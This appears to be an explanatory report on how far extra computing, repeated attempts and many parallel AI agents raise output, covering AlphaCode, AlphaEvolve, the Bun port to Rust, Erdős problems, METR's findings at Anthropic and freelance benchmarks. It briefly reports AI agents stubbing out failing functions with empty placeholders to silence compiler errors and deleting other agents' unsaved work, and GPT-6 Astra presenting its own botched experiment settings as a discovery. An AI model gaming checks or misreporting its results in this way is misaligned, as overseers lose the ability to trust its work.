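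The best method depends on the task. A score that combines many weaker checks chose the right answer to 86–93% of the mathematics problems, against about 81% for the judges, but did worse than a single judge on the science questions. Iyengar advises trying the options on a small set of problems with known answers before spending the budget.

### A hundred steps in a row

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to be right. If a program gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error with probability

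$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

This compounding is one reason agents finish short tasks more often than long ones. Retrying helps a lot if the program can check each step before going on. With one retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. The whole chain then succeeds with probability $0.9999^{100}$, or 99%, and needs only about 101 step attempts on average.

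If the only check comes at the end, the program has to repeat the entire chain. A 100-step chain takes an average of 2.7 runs, or 273 steps, to get one run with no errors. That may be practical, but a 1,000-step chain takes an average of about 23,000 runs, or 23 million steps. With a check and one retry at each step, the 1,000-step chain takes about 1,010 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. In this case, checking each step reduces the computing needed by a factor of more than 20,000.

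The calculation assumes that the check catches every error. If it misses one error in ten, the chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, and further retries barely change that, because the program repeats only the steps that fail the check. Retrying also can't undo some mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier.

### From a million programs to a better model

AlphaCode, from the AI company DeepMind, was an early demonstration of what very large numbers of attempts can achieve. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, had it write up to a million programs for each competitive programming problem, half in Python and half in C++. It ran them on the examples in the problem statement and discarded the ones that failed, about 99%. Thousands could still remain, so it ran those on new inputs and grouped the programs that behaved alike. It then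 submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. The grouping works as a kind of vote because correct programs tend to behave the same way, while wrong ones tend to differ.

| Programs written per problem | Solved without grouping | Solved with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

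Without grouping, writing a thousand times as many programs roughly doubled the share of problems solved. Grouping 100,000 programs worked as well as writing a million without grouping, so a better way of choosing among programs had about the same effect as ten times the hardware for writing them. In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode placed near the middle of the human competitors.

Li and colleagues noted that each further gain takes exponentially more programs, so generating more soon becomes too expensive. They also found that better models gain more from each tenfold increase in the number of programs and need far fewer to reach the same result.

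Two years later, Brown and colleagues tested the idea on SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repetition, because a problem counted as solved if any of the 250 repairs passed the benchmark's own tests. A developer facing a new bug may not have tests that good.

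A few attempts with a cheap model can also solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same scaffold, solved 26.7% for $51. This is probably the clearest result in favour of weak software on plenty of hardware, though it depends on having the tests.

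Since then, better models have surpassed much of what repetition could do. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems in a single run, including four that no model had solved before. Until then, all models together had solved 13. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems, but its model did better on the other 20, so prior access doesn't explain the result. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has since reported a score of 98% on a corrected version of the test.

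### Attempts that build on earlier ones

Independent attempts don't build on what earlier ones got right. Suppose a program needs ten improvements, and each attempt has a 10% chance of making any particular one. The chance of making all ten in one attempt is one in 10 billion. If the system can keep each improvement and then look for the next, it needs about ten attempts for each, or 100 altogether. This works only if the program's score rises after every improvement, because a score that rises only after the tenth doesn't show which earlier attempts to keep.

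AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works this way. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), language models then propose changes, and the system compiles and scores the results. It adds the best correct programs to a database and uses them to generate new proposals. It also keeps some variety among the programs so that they don't all get stuck on the same approach.

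One test was matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers that takes up most of the computing in AI models. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known methods for 38 of 54 table sizes and improved on them for 14. For four-by-four tables of complex numbers, it found a method that takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

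Running the evaluator can take a lot of computing. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for better bounds on how fast the work of multiplying matrices has to grow with their size. Scoring each candidate program took about five hours on a graphics chip. The researchers then checked the final result separately in exact arithmetic, because rounding errors could have made a wrong bound look right. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the computing used by evaluators grows in proportion to the number of calls to the language model, so making more attempts also requires more computing to check them.

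Writing a good evaluator also takes human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which hidden constraints and scoring rules guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Their work was worthwhile because one evaluator can score a huge number of programs. If a company does a job only once, having the expert do it would often be cheaper.

### Does more thinking improve research?

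In research, an attempt can take hours, and deciding what to try next is a large part of the work. In 2024 METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The agents scored higher when both had two hours per task, but the experts gained more from extra time and were ahead when both had 32 hours spread over several attempts.

The best models now do much better on long runs, at least on tasks with a clear score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results. The model being tested describes each experiment, and a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on one H100 chip. A run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total. The researchers gave 24 human experts the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt on each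 of the eight tasks.

Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reached comparable scores 2.3 times as fast as those experts in computing time, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a person. The model's result is averaged over six runs per task, while the human result comes from the best attempt on each. Paying for all six runs and keeping the one with the best validation score would probably give a better result, for less than a fifth of the price of one expert.

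Jaffe and Sherburn directly tested whether extra inference helps, using the older model Opus 5.0. They changed its scaffold so that it had to keep working while each experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment ended. On six tasks, this made it 1.38 times as fast at reaching a given score and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% interval for the speedup runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. Even a 1.38-fold speedup equals only 1.4 months of recent model progress on this test.

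All of this relies on a score that the model can look up after each experiment. In versions of four tasks that hid the score, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' speed to 0.54, and Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is biased against the models because the experts could still see the score. But there is a plausible reason for the drop: both models made up their own tests, and those of Opus 4.5, which came mostly from its training data, often predicted the real score poorly.

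Random variation can mislead researchers even when the score is visible. Two runs of the same experiment can score differently, so a researcher who tries 50 changes and keeps the one with the highest score may only have found the luckiest run. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation at the start and ignored any gain smaller than it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Researchers need some repetition to trust the results of their other attempts, even though it looks wasteful because it produces no new ideas.

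### Sixty-eight open problems

Open mathematical problems are a hard test of how far a good verifier and a large budget can go. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied, including only those for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

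GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The budgets were not quite equal in practice, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the meter used a cheaper model's. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405.

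They then ran Astra many more times, often with larger budgets and different settings. It solved five of the conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

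All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run. Some of that money went to solving problems 74 and 126 repeatedly, and the later solutions didn't always use new ideas. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom sorted the six disproofs of problem 74 into three distinct arguments and considered the two disproofs of problem 1 essentially the same.

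Extra attempts clearly helped with problems 548 and 571. If Astra's chance of solving each of them is one in three, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 98% of the time. But Astra also made two to five attempts at each of 56 other problems, 172 attempts in all, and none succeeded. If it had a 10% chance on each attempt, the probability of failing all 172 would be about 1 in 74 million. Its chance must have been lower than 10% on most of these problems.

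We can infer much less from a few failures on a single problem. With a 45% chance of success, five failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. The four models that scored zero are hard to judge for a similar reason. By the same 5% standard, a model that tries each of 68 problems once and fails them all could still have an average success rate of up to about 4%, and Astra scored only 3%. Astra's success on all ten attempts at problems 74 and 126 is better evidence of its lead, because an equally reliable model would be very unlikely to fail both.

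A model can also score zero despite finding a correct proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove an advanced result that the paper could cite. A model might find a proof like that and use up its $300 long before it finished translating the proof into Lean.

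Lean does not remove the need for mathematicians either. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in an article about other proofs by Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier case where an agent settled two readings of a question about the "density" of a set of numbers, but a third stayed open.

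By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the solutions. Astra had failed to solve twelve of these in Epoch's tests, and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra's failures were therefore weak evidence of what another system or a larger budget could do. But the solutions don't show that Astra would have succeeded with more attempts. In September, Epoch AI had noted that AI companies disclose little about the experiments behind their most impressive results in mathematics, which makes it hard to tell how much of the success comes from a better model and how much from more attempts.

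## How much can many copies achieve by working together?

Copies of a program can also divide a job among themselves instead of each attempting all of it. The gain depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. A thousand agents can translate a thousand unrelated letters at once, but they can't write a thousand-letter correspondence any faster than two agents can, because each letter has to answer the one before.

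The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out this limit in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a share $s$ of a job has to happen in sequence and $N$ workers split the rest evenly, they finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{N}}$$

Suppose an audit takes one accountant 100 days. Five of those days go to steps that must follow one another, such as planning the audit and writing the conclusions, and 95 go to checking invoices. With 95 accountants, the invoices take one day and the whole audit takes six, nearly 17 times as fast. With 100 million accountants, the invoices take almost no time, but the audit still takes five days. If 5% of a job is sequential, adding workers can't make it more than 20 times as fast.

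Amdahl's law limits how soon one job can finish, but not how many jobs a company can do. A company with a million audits can give each one to a different AI accountant, and none of them has to wait for another. Similarly, each menu or message that users gave Google Translate was a separate job. The limit matters when somebody needs a single large result, such as a new drug or a better AI model.

### Many ordinary minds and one better one

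In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a system to be far more capable than people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better. Adding chips leads most directly to the collective kind, which Bostrom expected to do best on problems that can be split into parts.

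A chess game doesn't divide well, since nobody can choose a good move for one corner of the board, so it is an interesting test of whether many ordinary minds can equal a better one. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won a close game in 62 moves. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world, played a similar game against about 143,000 people and only drew. They played freestyle chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, so memorised openings help little.

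So a crowd of mostly ordinary players can compete with one of the best players ever, but it may take a hundred thousand of them. Two games are very little evidence, and even this conclusion probably overstates what ordinary players can do, because strong young players recommended moves to the crowd in 1999 and the voters could follow whoever had the best analysis. A crowd of only beginners might have lost quickly, whatever its size.

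Another disadvantage of AI copies is that they differ from each other much less than people do. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, the copies would share the same biases. He adds that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, because a neural network is far easier to change than a brain.

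### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some large jobs divide very well once somebody has prepared them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to switch because the Rust compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and he estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year to translate it. The copies took 11 days in May 2026, in about 50 workflows that he supervised.

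Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, and Sumner told them to assume it was wrong. He tried this process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

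None of the code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 agents. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. The tests didn't need changing because they are written in a third language, TypeScript. Within two days of the first complete run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

The agents also got in each other's way. About two minutes into the main run, one of them set aside all the unsaved changes in the shared folder, another brought them back, and a third deleted unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands responsible. The disk was too small to give every agent its own copy of the project, so he made four copies and had 16 agents share each. Later, some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, so he added a rule against such workarounds.

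Much of the port's speed clearly came from the number of agents and their ability to work without sleep, so the port doesn't show that one agent gets more done in an hour than one engineer. If all 64 agents had worked day and night for 11 days, they would have worked about 17,000 hours, though they probably worked fewer. A team of four engineers works about 8,000 hours in a year.

Adding more agents would have helped less and less. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the Rust code in about two days. If a million agents had written it instantly, the port would still have taken about nine days, unless the later steps had also become faster. Those steps had to happen in order, because nobody can test a program before it compiles.

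The quality of the port is hard to judge from the tests alone. Liu (2026), a programmer, objects that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so no person has read all of it. He adds that tests check known behaviour but may miss rare errors or problems under heavy load. Sumner works for Anthropic and has an interest in the project looking successful.

Still, Bun isn't the only example. Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company moved 10 code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages in a month. All such projects benefit from an old program that already defines what the new one should do. When a program doesn't exist yet, somebody must decide how its parts fit together before a thousand agents can start on them.

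### When a second agent makes things worse

In experiments, teams of agents do much better than single agents on some tasks and much worse on others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others, they took orders from a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both. The table compares the average success rates of the worst and best types of team with that of a single agent.

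| Task | Worst type of team | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on websites | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Technical tasks on a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read about regulation while another reads company filings. A single agent works through the sources one after another and often doesn't get far. With a coordinator, the average success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

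In the Minecraft tasks, each action changes what the player can do next. To make one kind of wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and another to do the crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up steps they needed for the task.

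Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. A good model leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the team has to communicate just as much. Checking the agents' work also matters. By an estimate based on the agents' transcripts, errors multiplied the extra work 17-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and about 4-fold in teams with a coordinator. The two kinds of team differed much less in how many tasks they failed.

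These results are weaker evidence about enormous numbers of agents than they seem. Each team had the same total allowance of steps as the single agent, so the experiment tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing. A company with idle chips could give every agent a full allowance. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the software-repair and command-line results rest on only 20 problems each. The Minecraft losses would probably shrink with more computing per agent, but it is hard to see what a second agent could add to a task with three steps in a fixed order.

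*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) later varied the number of agents directly, in teams that built web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks' 1975 book on software projects, which argues that adding people to a late project makes it later. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight, but more as it grew further, and the team's total rose throughout. These results measure token use rather than speed or quality, so a buyer in a hurry might still want more than eight agents.

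Communication is a likely reason for the rising cost. Eight agents that all talk to each other form 28 pairs, 64 agents form 2,016, and a million form about 500 billion. With a coordinator, each agent needs only one connection, but the coordinator has to read every agent's reports. Sumner's agents avoided most of this communication because they shared a written guide and each group worked on its own files.

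### Does doubling the researchers double the progress?

Research is a harder case than translating code, because nobody has a finished version to copy. Two researchers who don't know about each other's work may make the same discovery, and the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Economists often allow for this by assuming that the pace of progress is proportional to

$$N^\lambda$$

where $N$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ is usually a number between 0 and 1. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Lower values mean that more of the extra effort goes to waste.

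For example, under Chan and colleagues' central estimate of 20 million automated researchers, a company that employs 2,000 researchers would have 10,000 times as many. The values of $\lambda$ in the table are only illustrations.

| $\lambda$ | Pace with twice as many researchers | Pace with 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 100 times |
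| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 16 times |

The same 20 million researchers thus increase the pace 1,000-fold or 16-fold, depending on a plausible-looking change in one number. The formula also applies only to a single moment. As researchers make the easier discoveries, the remaining ones usually take more effort, so the company needs more and more researchers to keep the same pace.

Trammell thinks the formula still overstates what extra researchers can achieve, because it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in any amount of time, even with a $\lambda$ of 0.3. He gives the example of engineers trying to cut the cost of making robots at a factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

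He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test a thousand changes at once. The effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools. If the tools allow only 50,000 people to work usefully at once, the company gets no more from 20 million automated researchers than from 50,000. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, its research would go 5 times as fast as with 2,000 people, instead of 100 times.

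In AI research, some of the limit comes from experiments. Some of the calculations in training a model need the results of earlier ones, so a company with more chips can train more models at once but can't shorten each run indefinitely. The rest comes from coordination, since a million researchers need a million useful plans that don't overlap. Trammell grants that AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of education. He expects this to raise the limit a lot, but only once.

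Progress after that depends on how quickly AI researchers improve their tools. If the tools improve at least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, they never become the bottleneck, and progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If the tools improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, progress accelerates more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

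Nobody knows which of these cases is realistic. Trammell says the question has barely been studied, and he thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see at what size they start to duplicate each other's work. Until somebody does this, we can't say whether the ceiling is a few thousand agents or many millions.

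### When experiments run short

AI systems that do research also need chips for their experiments, and those chips can't run the AI systems at the same time. A million extra AI researchers sharing the existing chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress in which AI systems keep improving AI software without extra hardware.

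Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can only partly replace each other:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of progress in AI software, $K$ is the computing available for experiments and $L$ is the amount of thinking that researchers do, all relative to today. The number $\rho$ describes how well thinking can replace computing. If it is negative, even unlimited thinking can't raise the pace above a ceiling. With $K$ fixed at 1, the term with $L$ shrinks to zero as $L$ grows, which leaves

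$$Y_{\max}=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}=2^{-1/\rho}$$

This is $2^5=32$, or about 30 times today's pace, for $\rho=-0.2$ and about 6 times for $\rho=-0.4$. The next table also applies the formula to smaller increases.

| $\rho$ | Pace with 100 times the thinking | Pace with 10,000 times | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| −0.1 | 8 times | 36 times | About 1,000 times |
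| −0.2 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4 times | 5 times | 6 times |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of how workers and machines replace each other in American manufacturing. Epoch AI researchers had used that study to argue that computing would stop an intelligence explosion early. Other economic estimates that Davidson mentions range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between about 2 and 100.

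Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling for AI research. The economic estimates come from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, so applying them to a 10,000-fold change is a huge extrapolation. They also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies find methods that make better use of whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of $\rho$ move closer to zero. AI researchers could similarly learn more from small experiments or stop unpromising ones early. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible because there are so many ways to save computing power.

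Other replies rely on better software rather than more copies. The economic estimates describe what happens when a company hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best at their company, rather than the typical one. The median guess was six times. He also points out that when AI programs become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality.

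These replies are reasonable if the AI systems improve, but they don't apply to a company whose software stays weak. Its millions of copies count as "more workers" in the economic estimates, and its chips run no more experiments than before. The objection about computing is therefore stronger against large numbers of weak researchers than against the improving systems Davidson has in mind.

He himself thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of computing power would hardly slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but might well stop the later ones. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software progress will be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training computing within a year, without new hardware. Much of the disagreement is about whether a ceiling of 6 times today's pace is believable, which depends on untested intuitions about AI research.

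### What AI has done to the pace of AI research

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company using its own AI to develop better AI. It has set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and in August 2026 it didn't believe its models had reached it, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It then invited METR to check this. After examining internal test scores and interviews for 11 weeks, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025.

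The main evidence of acceleration is an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

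Caution is warranted because the benchmarks consist of easily checked tasks and progress in the earlier years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate of 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it was hard to tell how much, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

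Doubling the pace is a large effect for a company but a small one compared with the estimated numbers of AI researchers. If the pace follows $N^\lambda$, doubling it takes $2^{1/\lambda}$ times as much research effort, which is 2.5 times as much for a $\lambda$ of 0.75 and 10 times for 0.3. A company with 2,000 researchers would therefore have gained about as much as by hiring 3,000 to 18,000 more. Chan and colleagues' 20 million is about a thousand times the upper figure. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their estimate assumes AI systems as good as top experts and uses all of a company's capacity to generate text, but it gives an idea of how far current AI is from that level.

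In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, saying the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Amdahl's law shows how both numbers could be true. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

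The amount of code being written supports the same conclusion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies a typical researcher's output has more than doubled. A comment on Kwa's post explains part of the reasoning. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportion, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase would mean that the other work had also become faster, or that researchers had found uses for much more code per project. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and AI may just write longer programs. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

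Most of this acceleration came from people working with AI. Agents did much worse when they did research alone. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, chips for experiments and $3,000 each to spend on running the model. They read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

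More computing power would probably not have helped, because neither agent used even half of its budget. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. The agents chose poor experiments and stayed with ideas that weren't working, although in their own reviews they had found many of the problems that human reviewers later raised. Two papers are a small sample, and the test used an older model than Anthropic's internal ones.

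In October, Owen and Bye came to a similar view in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an Epoch AI article subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

It is unclear whether adding more agents will soon run into Trammell's or Davidson's ceilings. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms serious enough to stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. In September, before METR's report, Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.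 He didn't have the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, where METR saw the acceleration most clearly.

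## How much usable work do AI agents deliver today?

Most counts of AI workers treat a day of an agent's output as a day of human work, whether or not the output is usable. To measure how much is usable, researchers have started giving agents jobs that people are normally paid to do and asking human judges whether they would accept the results.

### 240 freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built the test. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The work includes 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost the client more than $200.

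The agent gets the client's brief and the same files the freelancer had. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good, meaning a reasonable client would accept it.

At the release in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The systems did poor-quality work on nearly half the projects and left more than a third incomplete, and nearly one in five had basic technical problems such as corrupt files (Slashdot, *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find*).

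Less than eight months later, the best rate was more than six times as high. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Model | Share of projects accepted |
|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

For Fable 5, this means about 38 of the 240 projects. *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, from The Decoder, gives the rate as 16.1%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 21%, so the increase since 2025 is real, but the exact figure is uncertain. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may well do better.

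Part of the increase probably comes from a better setup. In the newer runs, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, its own graphics chip. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The researchers found that this improved the results and made a larger budget more useful, but they haven't yet measured how much further spending would help, which a company with idle chips would need to know.

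One project asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a new stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than the ones earlier AI models made, but its crudely rounded prongs still looked unprofessional. Another project asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen, which a client would notice only after opening the 3D file.

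The test probably understates what agents are worth to some clients, because it gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough. A client with $20 to spend might gladly accept a mediocre logo. But the test also leaves out physical work and projects that need direct contact with the client, and it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The acceptance rate could be higher or lower in the rest.

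Rejected work also makes the agents less cheap than they seem. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project. If it had reached that limit every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelance price of $633. The real cost was lower because most projects finished below the limit, but it doesn't include the client's time for reviewing the 84% of projects that were rejected.

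### Epoch tries to automate itself

Freelance projects arrive with a complete brief, whereas employees often have to work out what is wanted. To see how AI handles that, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026 that its own staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's researchers graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to employees.

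Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with average scores of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is the share of requirements met, not of tasks completed. An article that meets 13 of 20 requirements scores 65%, but an editor would still send it back. Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task.

The missing third also tends to be the harder part. The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis but worse on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A reader who doesn't know how to run such an experiment might have believed it. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar weaknesses when agents did AI research, although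 AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls those findings tentative.

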